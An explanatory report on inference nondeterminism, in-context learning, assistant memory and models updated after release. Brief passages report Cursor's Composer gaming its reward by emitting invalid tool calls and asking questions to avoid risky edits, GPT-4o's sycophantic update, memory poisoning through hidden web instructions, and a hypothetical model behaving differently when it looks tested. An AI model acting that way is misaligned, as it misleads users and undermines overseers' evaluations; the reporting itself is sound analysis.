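Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems in three ways. With standard software and no correction, the reward collapsed partway through. At about the same time, there was a jump in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between server and trainer, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The second run used importance weighting, which multiplies each token's contribution to the update by a ratio:

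weight = trainer's probability ÷ server's probability

This run stayed stable. So did the third, in which the two programs matched bit for bit and the divergence was exactly zero throughout.

Xin and colleagues repeated a training recipe that had collapsed in bfloat16 for an earlier team. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the model's success rate on competition mathematics fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With DETENT in both programs, the divergence stayed at zero for 600 steps and the reward reached 0.843, but each token took 1.18 times as long. Only the arithmetic differed between the runs, so rounding very likely caused the collapse. Importance weighting, which does not require exact agreement, also worked in He's experiment.

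### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that identical outputs are the wrong goal. A language model, in their view, represents a whole distribution of possible answers, and forcing it to give one answer per prompt hides what it can do. They make four claims about deterministic inference:

- It rewards models for memorising benchmarks.
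- It hides abilities that show up only when a model makes several attempts.
- It reduces many possible lines of reasoning to a single one.
- It makes models look safer than they are, because a rare harmful answer may never appear in a single run.

To support the first claim, they tested 17 models on four well-known language tasks, using the original questions and reworded versions. They divided each model's average accuracy on the reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals, so a ratio near 1 means rewording does little harm. In the "deterministic" condition, the model gave one answer with greedy decoding. In the "stochastic" condition, it gave ten answers at a temperature of 0.7, and they scored the most frequent one. Claude's ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 in the deterministic condition and 0.85 to 0.91 in the stochastic one.

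The experiment shows that a majority vote over ten attempts withstands rewording better than one greedy attempt, but not that determinism does any harm, because a deterministic system can hold the same vote. An operator with batch-invariant software can generate ten answers from ten recorded seeds, take the majority, and reproduce both the answers and the result the next day. The examples in vLLM's manual for its batch-invariant mode use a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers at a temperature of 1 and reproduced every one bit for bit in different batches.

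Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental rounding at the start of their paper, but then treat greedy decoding as if it gave the same determinism as batch-invariant kernels. Rounding would be a poor source of variety anyway, because it changes a greedy answer only where two tokens are nearly tied, and how often it does so depends on the server's traffic. Their statement that models are distributions "not fixed functions" is also a false contrast, since they describe a language model in their own first section as a fixed function whose output is a distribution.

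They are partly right, since one greedy run is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves, and a safety test that looks for rare failures needs many samples. They also accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging, regression tests and exact on-policy reinforcement learning, so the disagreement narrows to what the default should be.

They separate three possible goals for a service: the same bits every time, the same distribution of answers over many runs, and the same meaning even when the wording changes. In the load test by Xin and colleagues, 790 texts changed but only 33 answers did, so a service can often miss the first goal while mostly meeting the third. Many users need only the third, but the first helps an auditor who reruns a request to check that the provider ran the model it charged for.

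### What providers promise, and what has gone wrong

Commercial providers promise less reproducibility than is technically possible. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation in 2024 described results with a fixed seed as only "mostly consistent". OpenAI also provided a "system fingerprint", a code that helps programmers notice when the company has changed its set-up. Cohere's *Predictable Outputs* makes the firmer promise that consecutive requests with the same seed will return the same tokens, although a model update may invalidate the seed.

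Anthropic has removed sampling controls from its newer models. According to its release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a programmer changes the temperature from its default or changes top_p or top_k, which limit the tokens the decoder may choose. The reference for one of Anthropic's programming libraries lists top_p and top_k as unavailable for every model released after Claude Opus 4.6. Users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 therefore cannot request greedy decoding and have no easy way to tell variation due to rounding from ordinary sampling.

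Faults can change a service far more than rounding does. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the systems around the models, and states that the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had consistently poor results while others noticed nothing. The second bug, a faulty setting on one type of server, occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might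 find a Thai word in the middle of the reply.

The third bug came from a mismatch in precision. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware: Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. On the TPUs, the models calculated token probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some of the steps to 32 bits. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, and the software then dropped the most probable token. Engineers had noticed this at temperature zero in December 2024 and had added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the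 same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Its behaviour also changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic's routine tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company replaced the shortcut with an exact method and moved some more operations to 32-bit arithmetic, which slightly reduced efficiency.

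## Whether a model learns from what it reads without changing its weights

Users see chatbots improve even while the weights stay the same. A programmer who corrects a chatbot's coding style once may get the right style for the rest of the conversation, and perhaps in next week's conversation too. Rounding and server faults also change a model's answers, but without making them better. Whether the improvement counts as learning depends on the definition of learning.

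### Two definitions of learning

Under the narrow definition, a model learns only when its weights change. Transformer uses the word this way, and compares Claude to the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he can't form new memories. Researchers call improvement from examples or information in the context "in-context learning", but *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls that term a misnomer if learning requires permanently updating the system.

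The broad definition of learning includes any lasting improvement from experience, wherever the system stores it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) defines continual learning as the ability to improve through sequential experience, and its test accepts any combination of model and memory. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) also allows a learner to change its weights, edit its prompt or write to an external store.

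| Case | Do the weights change? | Does the improvement last? |
|---|---|---|
| Examples within one conversation | No | Until the conversation ends |
| Notes that software adds to later conversations | No | As long as the software keeps and finds the notes |
| Further training | Yes | Until later training overwrites it |

The definitions differ on the middle row. In ordinary use, a deployed model does not learn in the narrow sense, but a product that combines the same model with saved notes can learn in the broad sense. Some researchers also count the first row as learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, without requiring anything to last.

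### A code taught in three lines

Suppose a prompt contains these lines:

mib = 4

torp = 7

mib torp = 47

If the next line begins "torp mib =", a capable language model continues with 74. The words are invented, so the model could not have learned their numbers in training. The third line shows that the code puts the digits side by side; adding them would have given 11. The prompt does not contain the answer. In a new conversation without the three lines, the same model can only guess.

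The model learned part of this ability in training, because the training data is full of numbers written digit by digit. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes learning a new task in context from recovering one that the model met in training. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on how much is recovery. In a 2022 experiment, researchers gave models examples with random labels instead of correct ones, and performance hardly fell. This suggests that the examples mainly served to identify a familiar task. Later work found that larger models do follow deliberately switched labels. Recovery can't fully explain the invented code either, because only the prompt links "mib" to 4.

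### How attention can imitate a training step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that a model reading examples does something equivalent to training on them. They proved that one simplified attention layer can give the same answer as one step of gradient descent.

A model with a single weight w, whose output is w × x, again shows why. The context contains two examples of a rule, x = 1 with y = 3 and x = 2 with y = 6, and the task is to find y when x = 5.

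Ordinary training can start from w = 0. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the gradient is the sum of (wx − y)x over the examples, or −(3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = −15. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight is 1.5 and the answer is 1.5 × 5 = 7.5.

Attention gets there without changing a weight. Each example has a key and a value, and the position that needs an answer has a third item, a query. Attention multiplies the query by each key, which measures how relevant that example is, and uses the results to weight the values. Let each key be x, each value be 0.1 × y, and the query be 5. The output is then

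0.3 × (1 × 5) + 0.6 × (2 × 5) = 1.5 + 6 = 7.5

With η for the learning rate and q for the query, the general version is

(η Σ yᵢxᵢ) × q = Σ ηyᵢ × (xᵢ × q)

The left side represents training first and then answering, while the right side represents attention. Both are the same sum, bracketed differently. Starting from zero, one training step gets halfway to the correct answer of 15, and another attention layer can carry out another step.

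The simplified version leaves out the softmax that standard attention applies to the products of query and keys. To test whether training would find the solution unaided, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single simplified layer on a stream of regression problems, each with ten examples of a new random rule. The trained layer's error matched that of one gradient step, and its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand, apart from rescalings that make no difference. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. The group expected these findings to explain only a limited part of what happens in full language models.

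*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the idea to prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores. It shows that attention can imitate a reinforcement learning update, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues found an equivalence that does not require simplified attention. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, each attention layer passes its output to a small ordinary network. Let a be the list of numbers that attention passes on for a question by itself, and let d be the change in that list when the context is present. The small network's first set of weights, W, then computes W(a + d). To get the same result without the context, W would have to change by an amount ΔW such that

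(W + ΔW)a = W(a + d), which means that ΔW a = Wd

The smallest change that works is

ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is the list a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. With single numbers, let W = 3, a = 2 and d = 0.5. The context makes the result 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. The formula gives ΔW = 3 × 0.5 × 2 / 4 = 0.75, and a weight of 3.75 applied to 2 also gives 7.5.

Mathematicians call such a change "rank-1" because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, 8,192 numbers therefore determine all 16.8 million changes. The computer runs the ordinary calculation with the weights unchanged, and the output is the same as if the weights had been updated and the context were absent.

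Dherin and colleagues checked the formula on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two calculations agreed to within about one millionth. They also fine-tuned a model on the examples it would otherwise have read in context. The error fell in a similar way to when the model read the examples, and the real and implicit weight changes pointed in similar directions. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves that an exact weight change also exists for a block modelled on Google's Gemma, provided that certain intermediate values are not zero.

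The equation holds for any prompt, including one with nothing to learn from, and for a network with random weights, so it is limited as evidence of learning. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that any series of additions to a weight can be rewritten as gradient steps. The comparison with fine-tuning is better evidence of learning, but it comes from small models and simple regression tasks.

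The implicit change also differs for every token the model processes, so no single set of saved weights exactly replaces the text. Dherin and colleagues therefore used up to 100 sample questions to compute a single change as a compromise. In a one-layer model, this change had nearly the same effect as the text, including on new questions.

### Objections from ordinary language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that a network's ability to imitate gradient descent doesn't show that language models do so. The models in the supporting experiments were trained only on sequences of worked examples, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The hand-built weights are also unlike real ones. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that produce queries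 and keys would have to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

The second argument concerns the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than they did after fine-tuning, even with versions of gradient descent that are somewhat sensitive to order.

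They then directly compared reading examples with fine-tuning on four language tasks. Reading a few examples usually worked better than fine-tuning on them. On the news task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. The two methods also favoured different tokens.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that reading examples is the same as ordinary fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence against the claim that some part of the network performs a hidden gradient step, because Shen and colleagues could test only a few likely parts. They don't affect Dherin and colleagues' equation, which reproduces whatever the model does, including its sensitivity to order.

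Even a complete proof of the gradient theory would not satisfy the narrow definition. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that the implicit update disappears when the examples leave the context.

### How assistants remember between conversations

A chatbot's memory feature makes improvement last by saving text. For example, a user might mention a peanut allergy in March and ask for a noodle recipe in June.

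1. In March, the software picks out the allergy as worth keeping and writes a short note to a database.
2. In June, it searches the database for notes related to the new request. A common method converts each note and the request into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and selects the closest notes.
3. The software pastes the selected notes into the context along with the request.
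4. The model processes this longer context with the same weights as before, and suggests a recipe without peanuts.

Products differ in the second step. ChatGPT and Claude can condense past conversations into a profile of the user, which the software inserts at the start of each new conversation. Claude's stored information is in a separate database that, according to Transformer, it can consult much like an attached file. Engineers call the same method retrieval-augmented generation when it is used to search documents or the web.

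Retrieval is the weak point, because a request to plan a team dinner may not resemble the note about peanuts closely enough for the search to find it. Xu and colleagues compare such a memory to a diary, which, unlike a lesson someone has absorbed, helps only if its owner thinks to consult it.

A diary is easier to correct, however. A user can read a note and delete it, while removing one fact from a set of weights is difficult. Saved notes also carry a particular security risk. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and the software saves it as a memory, it can affect later conversations. Xu and colleagues cite an attack that planted such instructions successfully 98.2% of the time. They also give a simple formula for the chance of at least one harmful note after N interactions, each with probability p:

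1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a thousand, the chance after 1,000 interactions is about 63%. The formula assumes that the interactions are independent and that nobody detects or deletes the notes.

### Tests of what systems gain from experience

A strong model may do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from the earlier ones. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They measured the improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

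gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%.

One of the six tasks consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database has obscure column names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. The system earns more if it needs fewer exploratory searches. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, so some of what the system has found out becomes wrong. Other tasks include forecasting disease outbreaks and playing poker.

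The simplest method keeps the full history in the context. The alternatives include a notepad that the model rewrites, a program called Mem0 that retrieves the ten most relevant memories, and ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons. Selected results are:

| Method | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent that shortens its history when needed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
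| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. With the same model, ACE did much worse than full history, but Mem0 did just as well. The notepad did worse than full history with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but better with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where its gain was 9.4% against 6.2% for full history. Even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible gain. Systems often failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback. *MemoryBench* (2025), which used a language model to simulate user feedback, also found that memory systems used feedback poorly.

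Changing the weights does not automatically solve these problems. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a 2026 benchmark that covers both retrieval and training. Its questions concern news events, changes to open-source software and users' changing personal histories, and they test six abilities. For a user who has moved from Leeds to Oslo and now cycles to work, the questions might look like this:

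| Ability | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Acquiring a new fact | How do I get to work? |
| Replacing an old fact | Which city do I live in? |
| Resolving an indirect reference | What is the weather like in the place I moved to? |
| Combining new and old knowledge | Which currency do my local shops use? |
| Noticing unstated relevance | Where could I go for a walk this evening? |
| Recognising a gap in knowledge | What is my new street address? |

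Both retrieval-based and training-based methods failed systematically.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode off. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the best versions, raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%. It lost nearly all of that improvement after the next stage, on biology. A training method that pulls the model towards its own earlier outputs was the only one to finish three unrelated tasks with every score at or above its starting level.

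The methods ranked differently when tested on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA did best on the new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The training method that had done so well before fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts. A form of reinforcement learning picked up some new facts without such a drop, but did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback was noisy.

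The study concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. But none of its eight methods simply keeps the full history in the context, which was the most successful approach in the tests by Asawa and colleagues. Those tests included no method that updates weights, so neither study shows whether updating weights works better than keeping the full history.

### Whether long contexts make weight updates unnecessary

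Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, presents the case for long contexts before arguing against it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). On this view, training needs enormous amounts of data, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. Users care about how quickly the model learns within a conversation, and this has been improving. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context.

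At 50,000 tokens a day, 125 working days would produce about 6 million tokens. The longest contexts that Transformer reported in early 2026 held 1 to 2 million, so the gap is not enormous. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle.

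Patel doubts that a model trained on short tasks will learn well over months. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that performance may degrade when a company trains a model on short contexts and then runs it on long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Better training on long contexts could resolve this objection.

His other argument would still hold after that improvement. Lessons that stay in one conversation don't help the next user. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users, and none of this work improves the model. A company could share notes between users, but a context that grows with every user's experience would soon become unmanageable. Patel thinks that lessons must therefore go into the weights, and that compressing them this way also helps a model generalise. Xu and colleagues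 would put some lessons in the weights but keep private or temporary information in a store where users can delete it.

Steven Byrnes raises a different objection in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026). He argues that a model reading evidence can only choose among the ideas it can represent, so a longer context will not help if the right idea is not among them. The invented code shows that a model can represent new combinations of familiar parts, but it doesn't show whether a model can represent wholly new concepts.

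Xu and colleagues turn a similar worry into a theorem. Suppose that a field has 100 concepts and every question combines two of them, which makes 4,950 pairs. A model with a memory answers correctly when the memory contains the pair. On other pairs, assume that its accuracy can't exceed 60%, however many examples it reads. To reach 90% overall, the share of pairs in memory, s, must satisfy

s + (1 − s) × 0.6 ≥ 0.9

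so s must be at least 0.75, or 3,713 stored pairs. Training could need far fewer examples if a simple rule governs all the combinations, because the number then depends on the complexity of the rule and not on the number of pairs.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumed ceiling of 60%. If the model can infer the rule from a few examples in its context, as with "torp mib", the ceiling rises and the advantage of training disappears. Xu and colleagues accept this and report that different methods do better on different tasks in existing comparisons. To settle the question for a given field, they propose giving the same experience and amount of computation to a system with fixed weights and one that updates them, then testing both on new combinations. They have not run this experiment on a frontier model.

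## Models whose weights are updated after release

A deployed model can be treated as a fixed function only while its weights stay the same. Most chatbots go weeks or months between updates, but some systems change their weights every few hours, every minute, or even partway through reading a document.

### New checkpoints under an old name

A company usually updates a released model by training a new checkpoint, testing it and replacing the old one, without changing the product's name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in roughly its first year. Each involved new post-training, so people who chose "GPT-4o" at different times got different weights.

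Companies that sell model access to programmers often also offer versions labeled by date. The name GPT-4-0613 refers to a checkpoint from 13 June 2023, and a programmer who requests it should get the same weights until OpenAI retires it. Users of a chat product usually can't choose a fixed version. They also know little about how often the weights change, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

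A new checkpoint can change a model's behaviour considerably. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT to the several it already used in reinforcement learning. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

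OpenAI's standard tests of the checkpoint had looked good before release, and so had an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small group of users who got the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, the company edited the system prompt, which changed the model's behaviour but not its weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which it could do because it still had the old checkpoint. The restoration took about 24 hours.

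### Training on users' reactions every five hours

Cursor, a coding tool whose agent edits programmers' files, has replaced its checkpoints much more often. (DevOps.com reported in December 2026 that SpaceX, its new owner, had renamed it Grok Build.) Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains its Composer model on the reactions of its users. Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments, which can imitate a computer well but not the person supervising the work. Cursor's method avoids this problem by using real sessions:

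1. Programmers work with the current checkpoint, and the software records how they respond, usually within an hour of a suggested edit.
2. The company collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. A training program uses the rewards to calculate a change to all the weights.
4. Engineers run the new checkpoint through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
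5. If the results are good, the company releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so the sessions come from almost the same weights that the program is adjusting, which keeps the training on-policy, or nearly so. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.

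The model also learned to exploit two faults in the reward. Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Invalid calls therefore carried no penalty, and the model began to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. The model could also lose reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written, so it increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Engineers noticed the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

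Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of such tricks but also makes them harder to hide, because real users want their work done. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The GPT-4o update shows that this condition can fail, since users in OpenAI's A/B test liked a model that the company withdrew days later. Coding offers a more reliable signal than approval because programmers eventually delete code that doesn't work.

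Composer is still a fixed function between updates. When a programmer corrects it at noon, the weights in use don't change, but the correction may influence that evening's checkpoint, which also goes to other programmers.

Researchers are trying to make this kind of training easier to apply elsewhere. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a system that runs behind an ordinary chat interface, stores live interactions and trains the model on them in the background. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) deals with settings where the only feedback is text, such as an error message, which standard reinforcement learning can't use directly.

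### Recommenders that never stop training

Outside language models, companies have updated deployed networks continuously for years. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system in detail. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses it to recommend items such as short videos and advertisements, and continues to train it after release.

The system has two kinds of weights. Each user and each item has its own list of numbers, and a neural network combines the lists to predict, for example, whether the user will click. When someone clicks on a video, the software pairs the click with the information used to recommend it to make a new training example. A training server then adjusts the weights and, about once a minute, sends the lists that have changed to the servers that answer requests. The network's weights change more slowly, so the system copies them only once a day,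 when traffic is low.

Sending only the changed weights makes frequent updates practical. The whole model takes up several terabytes, but if 100,000 lists of 1,024 four-byte numbers change in a minute, the update is only about 400 megabytes.

Liu and colleagues tested whether frequent updates help by training a model on five days of public data about advertising clicks and then continuing the training over the next two days. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. The AUC was about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, and 79.80% with updates every half hour. In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continued training raised the AUC by 14% to 18%. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the live effect was so much larger.

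Recommenders are well suited to updates after release because people's interests can change within minutes. They are also structured so that changing one user's list doesn't affect anyone else's. In a language model, by contrast, most weights are used for many subjects at once, so a change meant for one subject can affect others.

### Weights that change while a model reads

Some experimental language models update part of their weights during a single call. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, treat the text a user supplies as training data. As the model reads, the software trains it to predict each next token, as in pretraining. After each batch of b tokens, it applies ordinary gradient descent:

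Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (1/b) × Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

W denotes the weights that may change, i is the batch index, η is the learning rate, and ∇ℓₜ is the gradient of the loss on token t. The sum is over the tokens in the batch.

Tandon and colleagues explain the effect with a network that has no attention, so it can use only the latest token. Ordinarily, it predicts the third token of a text from the second alone. With test-time training, it first predicts the second token from the first and takes a gradient step on the error. The updated weights carry some information about the first token, which can improve the network's prediction of the third.

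The full model has attention, but only over about the most recent 8,000 tokens. It updates its weights after every 1,000 tokens, so a text of 128,000 tokens leads to 128 updates. Only certain layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each has a similar layer beside it that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

Ordinary pretraining produces weights that work well as they are, but those weights aren't necessarily a good starting point for such updates. The training program therefore runs the updates on a training text, measures the loss along the way, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that loss. In the simplified network, updates without this preparation barely helped.

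With 3 billion parameters, the resulting model predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer at every context length tested, and it processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at recalling details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, the standard transformer found it 99% of the time and their model found it 6% of the time. The updates compress what the model reads, and compression loses details that look irrelevant, such as a passkey. Training on short texts also took 3.4 times as long as for a standard transformer.

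Google's *Nested Learning* arranges several blocks of weights in a chain and updates each on its own schedule. A block with an interval of C tokens stays fixed until C tokens have passed, then changes by the sum of the corrections since its last update. With intervals of 512 and 2,048 tokens, the faster block changes four times as often as the slower one. If the faster block loses something useful, the slower one may still hold it. In this scheme, an ordinary transformer is a model with a single block whose update frequency is zero.

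A 1.3-billion-parameter model built this way, called Hope, averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a standard transformer of the same size. The transformer was better at recalling details from its context. In another test, models had to learn two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in the context. A standard model lost most of what it had gained, while a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the standard model's results from learning each language separately.

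Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work was not a breakthrough and probably just made models forget a little less. He pointed out that people still have to supply neatly packaged training data. *Nested Learning* states that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to make room for more.

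These systems complicate the narrow definition of learning, under which a model learns when its weights change. *Nested Learning* classifies test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because whatever the model gains disappears with the context. If the system starts every new text from the same released weights, it is still a fixed function of its input, and the updates are intermediate steps. If an operator kept the changes from one text to the next, the system would no longer be a fixed function of the current text, because its output would also depend on everything it had read before.

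The systems differ greatly in how long their weights stay the same:

| System | What changes | Time between changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2024–25 | The checkpoint | About ten weeks on average |
| Composer | The checkpoint | As little as five hours |
| Monolith, network | The shared weights | A day |
| Monolith, lists | The numbers for active users and items | About a minute |
| Test-time training | Some layers in the last quarter of the network | 1,000 tokens |

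### Why the largest models stay frozen

As of early December 2026, no major developer appears to have released a general-purpose chatbot whose weights change while people use it. Transformer reported in January 2026 that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year.

*An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November study in which researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter open model access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model found an internal pattern that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. The edit produced a new checkpoint, whose weights stay fixed until they are edited again.

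One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. It can happen even in a model with two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With both weights at 1, the model has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. It then trains on a new example with inputs 1 and 0 and a correct answer of 3. Because the second input is zero, gradient descent changes only w₁, which rises towards 3. When w₁ reaches 3, the new answer is correct, but the answer to the old example is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

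The model has room for both answers, because weights of 3 and −1 would give 2 and 3. Training on only the new example can't find them, since nothing in it counts the old answer as an error. IBM describes three families of remedies:

- Replay mixes old examples with new ones. In the two-weight model, this would lead to the weights that fit both.
- Regularisation limits changes to important weights. A well-known version, elastic weight consolidation, slows the updates to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Here it would protect the old answer but also delay the new one.
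- Dynamic architectures add capacity for new skills.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular technique, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small corrections but would not turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

Choices made in pretraining also affect how well a model can learn later. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. Models pretrained with more weight decay than usual learned new tasks better, even in some cases where they had been worse at predicting text beforehand. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore get one that is harder to update.

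Developers can update a model despite forgetting. OpenAI updated GPT-4o with new post-training alone, and Cursor adjusts an existing checkpoint several times a day, though both companies could test each update and discard it before users saw it. Transformer therefore goes too far when it states that developers must retrain a model on everything it has already learned plus the new material.

Efficiency is another reason to keep one set of weights for everybody. Servers can batch many users' requests efficiently because the requests share the same weights. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a separate copy for each of a million users would fill 810,000 terabytes. LoRA makes personal versions much smaller but limits how much each one can learn. By Transformer's estimate, one set of added weights needs only as much memory as a short iPhone video.

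Updating one shared model avoids the storage problem but lets each user's feedback affect everyone else. Transformer warns that if each piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist. With personal versions, the difficulty is consistency. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says companies rely on static weights to build trust, because what worked yesterday should work today, and a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users.

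### How long a safety test remains valid

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also argues that if a model's weights change during use, earlier safety tests no longer describe the model people are using. At present, developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. A government institute that tests the model for dangerous abilities can rely on its report because users will get the same weights that it examined.

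Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from every accepted or rejected suggestion. Over six months, three things might go wrong without anyone attacking it:

- Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
- Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a good reason for their request. Training on their satisfaction makes the model refuse less, including when the reason is false.
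- The model comes to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a test, so the tests no longer measure its ordinary behaviour.

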